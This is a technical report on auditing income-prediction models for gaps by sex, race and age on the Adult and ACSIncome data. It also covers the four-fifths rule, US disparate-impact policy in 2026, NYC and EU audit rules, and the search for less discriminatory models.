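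This is about twice the usual gap at 50,000 dollars, and well above the difference of about 28 points that the rough calculation gives for the true labels at the median. A model can exaggerate a difference between groups because it must turn each probability into a yes or no. For example, about 59 per cent of men and 31 per cent of women are above the median, so the most accurate model that uses only sex predicts high income for every man and no woman, a gap of 100 points. At 50,000 dollars, most people in both groups are below the line, so such a model predicts low income for everyone and has no gap. Real models use much more than sex, but the high threshold in Adult still reduces this effect.

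Arcolezi and colleagues advise against setting the income threshold at the median, and suggest setting it below the 30th or above the 70th percentile because the disparities there are smaller. This advice is sensible if it means testing several thresholds, as they also recommend, but bad if it leads someone to choose a threshold because it makes the gap small. The table shows that raising the threshold can shrink the gap while making women's relative position worse. A lender should use the threshold its decision requires and then address any gap that results.

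### Other states and other years

Ding and colleagues built ACSIncome to replace Adult. It comes from the American Community Survey, which goes to about 3.5 million households a year and is mandatory by law. The 2018 version has 1,599,229 people and ten features. It uses almost the same inclusion rules as Adult and the same threshold of 50,000 dollars. Because incomes had risen since 1994, the threshold is closer to the median, and predicting low income for everyone is right only 63.1 per cent of the time. Logistic regression reaches 77.1 per cent and boosted trees 79.7 per cent. These models gain 14 to 17 percentage points over the constant prediction, compared with about nine on Adult.

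The gap between men and women can be much smaller on this task. In California, Cooper and colleagues measured 2.7 points for logistic regression, 7.4 for random forests and 7.5 for decision trees, all trained without the sex column. Their figures imply that the base rates differ by almost 12 points, so all three models have smaller gaps than the labels do. One likely reason is that ACSIncome has a single "husband/wife" category, whereas Adult has separate ones that reveal a married person's sex.

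Ding and colleagues' own experiments on ACSIncome compare White and Black people. Adjusting the decisions for each group to achieve parity lowered accuracy by less than one point in some states and by nearly five in others. LFR reduced the gap by ten points in some states and by almost nothing in others. A model that satisfied parity in its training state often violated it in other states.

They also compared one national model with a separate model for each state. The results below are for the whole country, and a negative gap means that the model selected Black people slightly more often.

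| Method | National: accuracy | National: gap (points) | By state: accuracy | By state: gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary boosted trees | 81.7% | 17.7 | 82.8% | 16.9 |
| LFR | 78.7% | 16.6 | 79.4% | 14.0 |
| Adjusted decisions | 79.2% | 0.3 | 80.2% | −0.6 |

Adjusting the decisions removed nearly all of the gap and lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points. LFR lowered accuracy more and left most of the gap, although its results on Adult and similar data had made it a standard method. Ding and colleagues conjecture that no method will beat adjusted thresholds on these tasks, because well-tuned tree ensembles are probably close to the lowest possible error.

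Testing models on data from a different year changed the results less than testing them on data from a different place. Models trained on 2014 data became slightly less accurate with each later year up to 2018, but their gaps stayed almost constant. This held with or without a fairness method. Four years is a short period, however, so the result does not show that a model trained on 1994 incomes would still have the same gap today.

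### Fronts at other cut-offs

The Pareto fronts for small networks on Adult all use an income threshold of 50,000 dollars. Moving the threshold to the median income would change both ends of the front. The majority-class classifier's error would rise from 24 to 50 per cent, and the most accurate models would have a demographic parity gap closer to 0.38 than 0.18.

Methods that narrow the gap with little loss of accuracy at a threshold of 50,000 dollars would lose much more at the median income. At 50,000 dollars, a lender who randomly mixed an accurate model with the constant prediction could reach a gap of 0.1 with an error of about 19 per cent. If the accurate model had an error of 20 per cent at the median, the lender would have to use the constant prediction for 74 per cent of people to bring the gap from 0.38 to 0.1, and the error would be 42 per cent.

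Weak training would probably also stop narrowing the gap if the income threshold were the median. At 50,000 dollars, it narrows the gap by pulling every probability towards the base rate of 24 per cent, so the network selects few people of either sex. At the median, the base rate is 50 per cent, and pulling every probability towards it leaves most people on the same side of the decision threshold. The network would therefore select about as many men and women as it would with more training.

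If tuning narrows the gap on Adult mainly by making networks select fewer people, it should work much less well at a threshold near 26,000 dollars, but it should still work there if it makes networks rely less on sex. Researchers could test this by running the same random search on the rebuilt data at both thresholds. So far, the loss of about two points of accuracy for a gap of 0.1 is a result for only one income threshold in one year.

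## Auditing by sex, race and age in the Adult data

The searches over small networks narrowed the gap between men and women. Adult also records race, age, native country and marital status, so an auditor can check the same model for gaps between other groups. The coding of each attribute and the size of each group limit what these checks can reveal.

### What the file records

Sex has two values, male and female. Race has five, and the groups differ greatly in size:

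| Race | People | Share of the file | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 41,762 | 85.5% | 25.4% |
| Black | 4,685 | 9.6% | 12.1% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 1,519 | 3.1% | 26.9% |
| American Indian or Eskimo | 470 | 1.0% | 11.7% |
| Other | 406 | 0.8% | 12.3% |

*FairTest* (2015), which describes a tool that searches data for disparities, reports matching rates for the three largest groups.

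Researchers often reduce race to white and non-white. Besse and colleagues do this for Adult, and *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) does it for a larger file from the same survey. On Adult, the merged non-white group has a base rate of 15.3 per cent, about 10 points below the white group's. Merging hides a larger difference, of almost 15 points, between Asian and Black people. In *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025), Lee, Antonio and colleagues showed that training for parity between white and non-white defendants in the COMPAS records narrowed that gap but left differences among the separate ethnic groups.

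Adult has no column for Hispanic origin, although the larger *Census-Income Database* in the UCI KDD Archive does. Native country is a poor substitute, because about 90 per cent of the people in Adult were born in the United States and the file doesn't record which of them are Hispanic. The difference in income between Hispanic and non-Hispanic people may be large. In the training file, 5.1 per cent of the people born in Mexico have high incomes (33 of 643), compared with 24.6 per cent of those born in the United States.

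Age is a whole number from 17 to 90. High earners in the training file are 44 on average and low earners 37, so a model that predicts income well will usually predict high income at a higher rate for middle-aged people than for young ones. An auditor has to choose age bands before measuring this gap, and its size depends on the bands chosen.

### Why deleting the sex column changes little

Besse and colleagues found that removing the sex column from Adult left both accuracy and the ratio of selection rates almost unchanged. *Fair Inference On Outcomes* (2017) also reports the same accuracy without the column. The relationship column, which gives each person's role in the household, explains much of this. The counts below are from the training file:

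| Role | Men | Women | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husband | 13,192 | 1 | 44.9% |
| Wife | 2 | 1,566 | 47.5% |
| Not in a family | 4,430 | 3,875 | 10.3% |
| Own child | 2,823 | 2,245 | 1.3% |
| Unmarried | 792 | 2,654 | 6.3% |
| Other relative | 551 | 430 | 3.8% |

Guessing the more common sex for each role would be right for 77 per cent of people, compared with 67 per cent for always guessing "male". The guess would almost always be right for husbands and wives, who make up 45 per cent of the file.

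Models trained on Adult rely heavily on the relationship column. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) trained a decision tree on Adult without the sex column, and the tree's first split was on relationship. *Towards a Measure of Individual Fairness for Deep Learning* (2020) found that the predictions of a network with two hidden layers were more sensitive to relationship than to any other feature, including education and occupation.

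*Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* suggests that the ideal repair would remove indications of sex from the relationship column, for example by merging "Husband" and "Wife" into "spouse". This would hide the sex of married people, but it would probably not remove much of the gap in selection rates between men and women. Suppose a model selects 40 per cent of spouses and 3 per cent of everyone else, regardless of sex. Spouses make up 61 per cent of the men but only 15 per cent of the women, so the model selects 25.4 per cent of men and 8.4 per cent of women. That gap of 17 points is about the same as an ordinary model's.

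The file has more than eight husbands for every wife, which is odd for a survey of households, possibly because of how income was recorded. *uci census codebook*, a copy of the original notes, describes the label as "agrossincome" split at 50,000 dollars. This is apparently adjusted gross income, a figure from tax returns. Most married couples in the United States file one return together. If the survey recorded a couple's joint income under the husband, the rule that excluded incomes of 100 dollars or less would have removed most working wives. This is only an inference, but it would also explain why the remaining wives have a slightly higher base rate than the husbands. Part of the gap on Adult would then come from comparing couples' incomes with single people's.

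Features other than relationship can also be proxies. *Fairness-Aware Learning with Prejudice Free Representations* (2020) flagged weekly hours as carrying information about sex, and mainly native country as carrying information about race. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) treated marital status as the sensitive attribute and found that relationship was essentially a more detailed version of it. It also found that part of a decision tree acted as a proxy for marital status by combining age, sex and capital losses.

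### How to test a feature for proxies

Most people in Adult have the same native country, which reveals little about their race, but some of the rarer countries almost determine it. A correlation averages over everyone, so it can miss features like this. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, therefore tests each feature by its most revealing value.

The test divides the odds of belonging to a group among people with a given feature value by the odds in the whole file. The result is called a Bayes factor. The training file lists 1,566 women and 2 men as "Wife", so the odds of being a woman are 783 to 1 for that value. The whole file has 10,771 women and 21,790 men, which gives odds of 0.49 to 1. The Bayes factor for "Wife" is therefore about 1,580. For "Unmarried" it is about 7, so that value is much weaker evidence that a person is a woman.

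The auditor chooses a Bayes factor B that counts as too revealing. If a group's share of the file is π, the test flags any feature with a value for which the group's share reaches

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ).

With B = 19, the limit is about 90 per cent for women and 67 per cent for Black people. A fixed limit of 95 per cent would be unfair to rare groups, because it would require a Bayes factor of about 614 for a group that makes up 3 per cent of the population, compared with 19 for a group that makes up half. On Adult, Sharma's test flags "Husband" as a proxy for men, "Wife" as a proxy for women, and some native countries as proxies for race.

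Deleting a flagged feature also loses whatever else it reveals about income. Sharma instead trains a second model to add a correction to the feature, based on the person's other features, until the feature passes the test. Predictions are better with the adjusted feature than with no feature at all. But the test covers one feature at a time, so a model can still infer sex from several together, and the parity gap may remain.

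The most accurate rule for achieving parity without access to sex infers it from the other features, so removing every trace of sex is also not the best approach. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, build on a proof of this for models that predict a number. They warn that estimating each person's group and then applying that group's correction generally fails. In their illustration, this shortcut left the original gap in place.

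A small gap doesn't prove that a model ignores sex either. The model might favour women on one feature and penalise them on another, and the two effects could cancel. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* describes a check that calculates how much each feature contributed to each prediction, then trains a second model to predict people's sex from those contributions. If the second model does better than chance, the first model treats men and women differently.

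### Small groups and the largest gap

Suppose a validation set has 11,700 people and a group makes up 1 per cent of it, or 117 people. If the model selects a tenth of the group, the standard error of that rate is

√(0.1 × 0.9 / 117) = 0.028.

The 95 per cent interval for the true rate runs from about 5 to 15 per cent. Narrowing it to one percentage point either way would require about 3,460 people, more than seven times the number of American Indians and Eskimos in the entire file.

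The usual measure for several groups, the highest selection rate minus the lowest, makes this worse because it picks out the most extreme rates. Suppose the model from the earlier example, which selects 19 per cent of both men and women in the long run, does the same for every race. On a validation set of 14,650 people with Adult's mix of groups, it would show roughly these gaps by chance alone:

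| Groups compared | Number of groups | Average measured gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 2 | 0.6 |
| Races | 5 | 5.5 |
| Each combination of sex and race | 10 | 11 |

A search that capped the largest gap among the ten combined groups at 0.1 would reject this perfectly equal model about half the time.

*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) found this kind of statistical bias in many of the measures that summarise differences across groups. *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) says that the bias inflates the average deviation, the largest deviation and the variance. A developer who trusts the inflated figure may give up accuracy to fix a disparity that does not exist. The bias also depends on how the auditor divides people into groups, so a gap across five races is not comparable with a gap across ten groups that combine race and sex.

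To correct the variance of the groups' rates for noise, the auditor subtracts the average of their squared standard errors and replaces any negative result with zero. Leaving out small groups would also reduce the noise, but *De-biasing "bias" measurement* warns that this can further marginalise people who are already marginalised.

### Combined groups

A classifier can satisfy parity between men and women and parity between races without satisfying it for Black women. Kearns and colleagues, as Grazioso and colleagues recount, warn of this problem and call it fairness gerrymandering, after the drawing of electoral districts to produce a desired result. The table uses invented selection rates to show how it could happen with the white and Black people in Adult's training file.

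| Group | People | Base rate | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 19,174 | 31.8% | 18.4% |
| White women | 8,642 | 11.9% | 23.6% |
| Black men | 1,569 | 18.9% | 39.8% |
| Black women | 1,555 | 5.8% | 0% |

This model selects 20 per cent each of men, women, white people and Black people. Auditing sex and race separately would reveal no gap, even though the model rejects every Black woman. An accurate model is unlikely to behave exactly this way, but a smaller version of the problem could easily go unnoticed.

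Lee and colleagues point out that a classifier with parity across all the combined groups must also have parity on each attribute, because the rate for women, for example, is an average of the rates for white women, Black women and so on.

Checking every combination of sex, race and age is difficult because some groups are small. A validation set with 30 per cent of Adult would contain about 690 Black women but only about 55 American Indian or Eskimo women. Equal opportunity is even harder to check because it compares only high earners, and only about 40 of those Black women would be high earners.

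Kearns and colleagues require parity across a very large class of subgroups, but weight each group's gap by its share of the population. This reduces the effect of noise, but it also makes real harm to small groups count for less. If a model that selects 20 per cent of people overall rejected every American Indian or Eskimo woman in the Adult data, the weighted gap would be less than 0.001, because these women make up only 0.4 per cent of the data.

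### Tests that adapt to group size

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, replace the fixed limit on the gap with a statistical test of whether chance could explain the difference between a group's selection rate and everyone else's. They use the ordinary formula for a confidence interval if at least 30 people were selected and at least 30 rejected, both inside and outside the group.

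If any count is smaller, they use a Bayesian method:

1. Start by treating all possible selection rates as equally likely.
2. Update this starting assumption with the four counts.
3. Draw many pairs of rates that fit the result and calculate the difference for each pair.
4. Take the middle 95 per cent of the differences as the interval. If it excludes zero, report a violation of parity.

The audit covered boosted trees trained on Adult, with the tests applied to groups by race, sex, four age bands and every combination of these. The table gives intervals for four of the groups. A negative number means the model selects members of the group less often than everyone else.

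| Group | People | Ordinary interval (points) | Bayesian interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18 of "Other" race | 2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −19.0 to 48.8 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −27.1 to 4.1 | −17.6 to 17.6 |
| White women over 65 | 210 | −18.2 to −12.3 | −17.4 to −11.5 |
| Black people | 1,522 | −13.0 to −9.7 | −12.7 to −9.7 |

The first row shows why the ordinary formula fails for tiny groups. The model selected neither of the two girls, so the formula estimates a rate of zero with no uncertainty. The Bayesian interval for the true selection rate runs from about 1 to 69 per cent, which is too wide because hardly any 17-year-old earns 50,000 dollars. When Ferrara and colleagues based the starting assumption on the training data, the upper end fell from 48.8 points to about 4. The choice of method makes almost no difference for the two larger groups.

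On Adult, a fixed limit of 0.1 on the gap wrongly flagged a small group whose difference could have been chance and wrongly passed a large group whose smaller difference was clearly real.

The tests cannot detect discrimination against very small groups. If a model rejects 90 per cent of people overall and treats a group of 35 no differently, the chance that it rejects all 35 is 0.9³⁵, or about 2.5 per cent. That is the usual cut-off on each side of a two-sided test, so with fewer people, even rejecting the whole group isn't convincing evidence of discrimination. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara's 2026 doctoral thesis, calls this range the "no-power zone". Passing the test in this range doesn't show whether the model treats the group equally.

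Over 20 random splits of Adult, the tests found 1,097 violations, or about 55 per split among up to 88 groups. Each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, so about four groups per split would fail even under perfect parity. Most of the violations are therefore probably real, but a single failure among dozens of groups is weak evidence unless the auditor corrects for the number of tests.

### Does parity by sex help or harm parity by race?

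Narrowing the gap by sex should also narrow the gap by race a little, because women are 49 per cent of the Black people in Adult but only 31 per cent of the white people. If a model selected 25 per cent of men and 8 per cent of women of every race, it would select 3 percentage points fewer Black people than white people. Parity by sex would remove those 3 points. The actual effect also depends on which women the model starts selecting and which men it stops selecting.

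Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, applied 11 fairness methods to four kinds of model, including a network with five hidden layers. They measured demographic parity, equal opportunity and average odds, which gives 132 combinations of method, model and measure for each target attribute on Adult. Methods aimed at sex made fairness by race worse in 44.7 per cent of the combinations, and methods aimed at race made fairness by sex worse in 56.8 per cent. These figures count even tiny declines, so they don't show how serious the harm was.

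Reject option classification, one of the methods, changes uncertain predictions in favour of the disadvantaged group and against the advantaged one. If the target is sex, white women gain and non-white men lose, which can widen the gap by race. *Adaptive Fairness Improvement Based on Causality Analysis* (2022) reports a similar case, in which adjusting the predictions of a neural network trained on Adult improved parity by sex but worsened it by race.

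In *Proxy Fairness*, Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (2018) found a case where correcting selection rates by sex also improved them by race. They trained a classifier on Adult without sex or race as inputs, then adjusted the scores of each sex separately. Their target was accurate coverage, meaning that each group's selection rate equals its base rate. The average coverage error across races fell from 3.7 to 2.2 points, compared with 2.1 when they adjusted by race directly. Accuracy fell by 0.6 points. Adjusting by sex probably worked because the original classifier selected too few people in most groups, so raising selection rates for both sexes helped most races too. With equal opportunity as the target, adjusting by sex barely reduced the disparity across races. They did not test demographic parity.

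For someone who cares about both attributes, it is safer to include both in the objective. Chen and colleagues tried this on five data sets, measuring the largest difference between combined groups. Reweighing the training examples improved fairness in 90 per cent of cases, while reject option classification did so in only 7 per cent. Average accuracy fell only slightly more with two attributes (2.4 per cent) than with one (2.1 per cent), but the fall in the F1 score, which gives more weight to mistakes about the rarer class, roughly doubled from 0.8 to 1.7 per cent. On Adult the rarer class is high earners, so anyone who checks only accuracy could miss much of the damage.

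*FairRF* extends the search over random forests to combined groups and reports better results than an earlier method designed for such groups. The searches over small networks did not report gaps by sex and race for the same networks, so their effect on the gap by race is unknown. If tuning narrows the gap by sex mainly by selecting fewer people of both sexes, it probably narrows the gap by race too, without improving either group's relative position.

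### What the survey weights are for

The gaps reported so far are calculated by counting each person in the file once, so they describe the file and not the US population. The fnlwgt column contains the survey weights needed to describe the population. According to the UCI KDD Archive, the equivalent column in the larger file gives the number of people each record represents.

The Census Bureau adjusts the weights to match three sets of independent population estimates: the number of people aged 16 and over in each state; the numbers by Hispanic origin, age and sex; and the numbers by race, age and sex. Matching one set disturbs the match with the others, so the Bureau goes through all three six times, according to the fuller notes on Hugging Face.

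The average weight in Adult is about 190,000. If the weights were whole numbers of people, the file would represent more than nine billion people, so the last two digits must be decimals. The average record therefore represents about 1,900 people, and the whole file about 93 million.

To estimate a group's selection rate in the population, an auditor adds up the weights of the selected people and divides by the total weight of the group. Suppose a validation set has 100 women, of whom 50 represent 3,000 people each and 50 represent 1,000 each. If the model selects 4 women from the first 50 and 10 from the second, the unweighted rate is 14 per cent, but the weighted rate is (4 × 3,000 + 10 × 1,000) / 200,000, or 11 per cent.

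Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because people with large weights count for more. The weights in Adult's training file have a standard deviation of about 106,000, which by a standard approximation widens confidence intervals by about 14 per cent. This matters most for small groups. Weighting also cannot account for the people whom Becker's filters removed, such as those who did not work, so a weighted gap would describe only the part of the 1994 population that meets the file's conditions.

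According to the UCI KDD Archive, real analysis must use the weight but classifiers should not. Many studies on Adult instead use fnlwgt as one of the fourteen input features and leave it out when they measure the gap. Since the Bureau sets the weights partly by race, sex and Hispanic origin, the column could act as a weak proxy for those attributes.

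## Deployed systems: what a legal or commercial audit requires

An audit of a deployed system starts from decisions about real applicants. The auditor counts how many people in each group applied and how many got the job, loan or account, then compares the selection rates. The people in the Adult data did not apply for anything, and predicting that a woman earns less than 50,000 dollars does not grant or deny her anything. A parity gap on Adult therefore describes a model and is not evidence that anyone was harmed.

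The audit also has to cover the whole selection procedure, because an employer may invite only the 50 highest scorers or let managers overrule the model. In either case, the actual gap in selection rates can differ from the gap measured at a threshold of 0.5. Selection rates are practical for a legal test because they can be calculated without true outcomes, which are often missing for people who were turned down.

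### The four-fifths rule

The best-known legal test comes from US guidelines on hiring, which several federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), enforcement agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest rate of any group. This rule of thumb applies to race, sex and ethnic groups and helps agencies decide which cases deserve attention. Failing it does not by itself establish that an employer broke the law.

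Suppose an employer used the model from the worked example, which selects 25 per cent of men and 8 per cent of women. The ratio of the two rates is 0.32, far below the 0.8 needed to pass. If the model still selected 25 per cent of men, it would have to select at least 20 per cent of women to pass, which is 972 of the 4,860 women in the validation set instead of 389.

The rule limits the gap to a fifth of the higher selection rate, so the permitted gap shrinks as the model selects fewer people:

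| Men selected | Fewest women selected to pass | Largest gap that passes (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 10 |
| 25% | 20% | 5 |
| 12.5% | 10% | 2.5 |
| 5% | 4% | 1 |

The weakly trained model that selects 12.5 per cent of men and 4 per cent of women meets the tuning experiments' limit of 0.1 on the gap in selection rates, but it fails the four-fifths rule as badly as the original model. A model with a gap of exactly 0.1 passes the rule only if it selects at least half the men. Only 30.4 per cent of the men in Adult have high incomes, so such a model would misclassify at least 19.6 per cent of men. The networks reported to meet the limit could therefore easily fail the four-fifths rule, and their published errors and gaps are not enough to determine whether they do.

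The limit of 0.1 can also be stricter than the four-fifths rule. A model that selects 90 per cent of men and 75 per cent of women exceeds the limit, with a gap of 15 points, but passes the four-fifths rule, with a ratio of 0.83.

An employer can pass without losing much accuracy if it may set a separate threshold for each sex. With the invented scores from the theory section, the best pair of thresholds for reaching a ratio of 0.8 selects about 19.4 per cent of men and 15.5 per cent of women. This adds about 0.8 points of error, compared with 1.4 for exact parity. But Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US federal law against job discrimination, forbids employers from using different cut-off scores by race or sex in hiring tests.

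### US federal policy since 2025

The four-fifths rule supports the legal doctrine of disparate impact, under which an employer can be liable for a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a group, even without intending to discriminate. In *Title VII and AI* (May 2023), the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, explained how the doctrine applies to hiring software. The federal government has since turned against the doctrine.

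Executive Order 14281, issued in 2025, led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop disparate impact, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department announced a legal opinion that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to discriminate by race. Clark Hill's *DOJ Opinion on EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines* (2026) links the opinion to that order.

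ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported that the Education Department also rescinded its disparate impact rule in July. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reported that the Federal Trade Commission then gave up disparate impact cases.

The four-fifths rule is also being withdrawn. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) described a plan to rescind the 1978 guidelines, with a final rule projected for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. The proposal later went to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The commission voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026 to rescind the guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, according to the HR site TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. On the same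 day it voted to stop collecting large employers' annual figures on workers' race and sex, which investigators had used to look for signs of discrimination, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026).

The Justice Department's opinion does not amend Title VII or bind courts, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. Private plaintiffs and state agencies can still sue over disparate impact, according to National Law Review, and courts may keep using the principles in the guidelines after the EEOC withdraws them. An employer that stops measuring selection rates could therefore still be sued, and would have less evidence for its defence.

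### New York City and the European Union

Federal enforcement has retreated, but some states and cities have added their own requirements. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires employers who use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check each tool for bias. The audit must be no more than a year old, and the employer must publish a summary. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool produces scores instead of decisions, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median in place of the selection rate.

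The audit has to report these ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by the two combined. For the invented model that rejected every Black woman, the problem would show up only in the combined ratios. An auditor may leave out groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data, whose rates are the noisiest. On Adult, an auditor could therefore leave out the two smallest racial groups altogether.

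The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.32 and keep using the tool. A plaintiff could then cite that figure in a disparate impact case.

The European Union's AI Act deals with a different obstacle, which is that auditors may not have the data they need. European data protection law restricts the use of especially sensitive information, including racial or ethnic origin. As adopted in 2024, Article 10(5) of the Act lets providers of high-risk systems use such information where detecting and correcting bias strictly requires it. The main conditions are:

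- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough
- the provider pseudonymises the data, secures it and controls who has access
- the provider does not pass it on to others
- the provider deletes it once the bias has been corrected or the retention period ends
- the provider records why the processing was necessary

High-risk systems include many used for hiring and credit scoring, but not those used to detect financial fraud. Sex and age are not on the list of especially sensitive information, so an audit by sex needs only an ordinary legal basis. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other systems and postponing the duties for high-risk ones, so a firm needs to check which version is in force.

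### Less discriminatory alternatives

A disparate impact case under Title VII has three steps, which *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) sets out:

1. The plaintiff shows that a neutral practice leads to systematically different outcomes for a protected group.
2. The employer shows that the practice serves an important and legitimate business goal.
3. The plaintiff shows that a less discriminatory alternative exists, one that the employer could have found without undue hardship and that would serve the same goal with less disparity.

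For a model, the third step is to ask whether an equally useful model has a smaller disparity. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that one nearly always exists, because a prediction task usually has many models of about equal accuracy whose disparities differ. It concludes that businesses should make reasonable efforts to search for less discriminatory models. The random forests that Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues trained on Adult are consistent with this argument, since equal-opportunity differences varied by 15 points among forests within one point of the best accuracy.

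A tuning run produces the kind of evidence that such a search needs. It trains hundreds of models for the same task, and the developer can record the error and selection rates of each. Suppose a firm uses the first model in this invented log:

| Model | Error | Men selected | Women selected | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In use | 15.0% | 25.0% | 8.0% | 17.0 | 0.32 |
| J | 15.1% | 24.0% | 11.0% | 13.0 | 0.46 |
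| K | 16.6% | 16.0% | 6.0% | 10.0 | 0.38 |
| L | 17.2% | 12.5% | 4.0% | 8.5 | 0.32 |

Model J is the best candidate for a less discriminatory alternative. It has nearly the same error and selects more women, though it would still fail the four-fifths rule. Model L has the smallest gap only because it selects half as many people of each sex. A firm with a fixed number of vacancies would have to lower L's threshold to fill them, which would change the gap. The firm should therefore compare models at the number of people it needs to select.

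Whether K counts as an alternative depends on how much accuracy a firm must be willing to lose. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) argues that no purely quantitative definition can settle this and that the law has to rely on a standard of reasonableness. The Justice Department's opinion is stricter and would require plaintiffs to show that the alternative is equally effective, according to *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026). Under that requirement, a tuned network with an error of 0.166 would probably not count as an alternative to a logistic regression with an error of 0.148, despite its smaller gap.

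Chance also limits how precisely anyone can establish that two models are equally useful. Suppose the firm tests J and its current model on 14,650 new people, and the two models disagree on 600 of them. The standard error of the difference in their error rates is about √600 / 14,650, or 0.17 points. The measured difference of 0.1 points is therefore compatible with J being anywhere from 0.4 points worse to 0.2 points better.

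### Why an unsuccessful search proves little

If a search finds a better model, anyone can test it, but a search that finds none may have missed one. For example, if one configuration in a hundred qualifies, a random search with 100 trials has a 37 per cent chance of missing all of them (0.99¹⁰⁰), and one with 300 trials still has a 5 per cent chance.

More trials do not help if the right model is outside the search space. Someone who tuned only small networks on Adult would miss the boosted trees that Schmucker and colleagues found to be more accurate at the same limit on the demographic parity gap. Wilms and Heitz note more generally that searching a restricted set of decision rules cannot resolve whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. Their theoretical front covers every possible rule, including those with a different threshold for each sex, so it could show that an alternative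 exists even when no employer could lawfully use it.

The firm also has an incentive not to search very hard. It controls the budget, the settings and the definition of "equally useful", so a report that 200 configurations produced nothing better is weak evidence unless outsiders can inspect those choices. Plaintiffs want a thorough search but rarely have the firm's data or computing power. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* proposes a method for working within these limits. Wilms and Heitz say it needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the contested model's size and of how much data the firm trained it on.

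Laufer and colleagues also identify mathematical and computational limits on how efficiently a firm can search, but they show that these limits are weak in a formal sense. So the difficulty of a complete search is a poor reason not to search at all.

### Using sex to choose a model or to judge a person

A developer needs to know the sex of the people in the validation set to compare selection rates during tuning, but the chosen model can then score applicants without that information. If the system uses a separate threshold for each sex, it needs each applicant's sex to make the decision, and two people with the same score can get different answers because of their sex.

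The distinction matters commercially as well as legally. Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues (2021) object in *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization* that adjusting thresholds would force companies to ask every client about ethnicity, religion or gender. Tuning requires this information only for a sample.

The line is not entirely clear, because a model can infer sex from proxies, as PF-SMG seems to have done on Adult. Choosing a model for its effect on a group may also be legally risky in the United States. The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, told NPR that using demographic data to motivate decisions about workers, even in part, is unlawful. She was talking about hiring and promotion, but an employer could reasonably worry that her argument also applies to choosing software.

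### Tuning a bank's fraud model

Cruz and colleagues tested tuning on more than 500,000 applications to open a bank account, collected over six months. About 1 per cent were fraudulent. The bank wanted to catch as many of these as possible while wrongly flagging fewer than 5 per cent of honest applicants. A false positive means an honest person is refused an account, so the researchers measured fairness by dividing the lowest false positive rate of any age group by the highest. A ratio of 1 means honest applicants of every age have the same chance of refusal.

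The search covered five types of model, their hyperparameters, and three ways of rebalancing the training data. Across all methods and runs, it trained over 10,000 models. The fair versions of each method maximised a weighted sum of fraud recall (the share of frauds caught) and the fairness ratio. One of them, FB-auto, is a version of Hyperband that changes the weight as it goes. The weight on recall is

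0.5 × (average fairness − average recall) + 0.5,

so whichever score is lagging behind gets more attention. The table shows test results averaged over 15 runs:

| Search | Frauds caught | Fairness ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperband | 68.4% | 0.35 |
| FB-auto | 64.0% | 0.74 |
| TPE, a Bayesian method | 68.5% | 0.34 |
| TPE with fairness | 59.2% | 0.80 |
| Random search | 68.1% | 0.45 |
| Random search with fairness | 62.6% | 0.69 |

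In relative terms, FB-auto raised the fairness ratio by 111 per cent and lowered recall by 6 per cent compared with ordinary Hyperband. The bank would miss about 44 more frauds in every thousand, but Cruz and colleagues calculate that it would also approve 411 more accounts a month for honest older applicants. A commercial audit needs both figures, because the bank can put a price on the missed frauds.

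The result is stronger than the evidence for small networks on Adult in one respect, because the developers set each model's threshold to suit the limit on false positives, whereas the Adult searches left it at 0.5. The improvement is unlikely to come from models that flag almost nobody, since they would catch almost no fraud. The study also found mostly convex fronts, which weighted sums can cover completely.

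But a model can have equal false positive rates without meeting demographic parity. If one age group commits more fraud, the model can refuse honest applicants at the same rate in every group and still refuse a larger share of that group overall. The bank result therefore can't be used to estimate how much predictive performance would be lost by narrowing the parity gap, either at the bank or on Adult.

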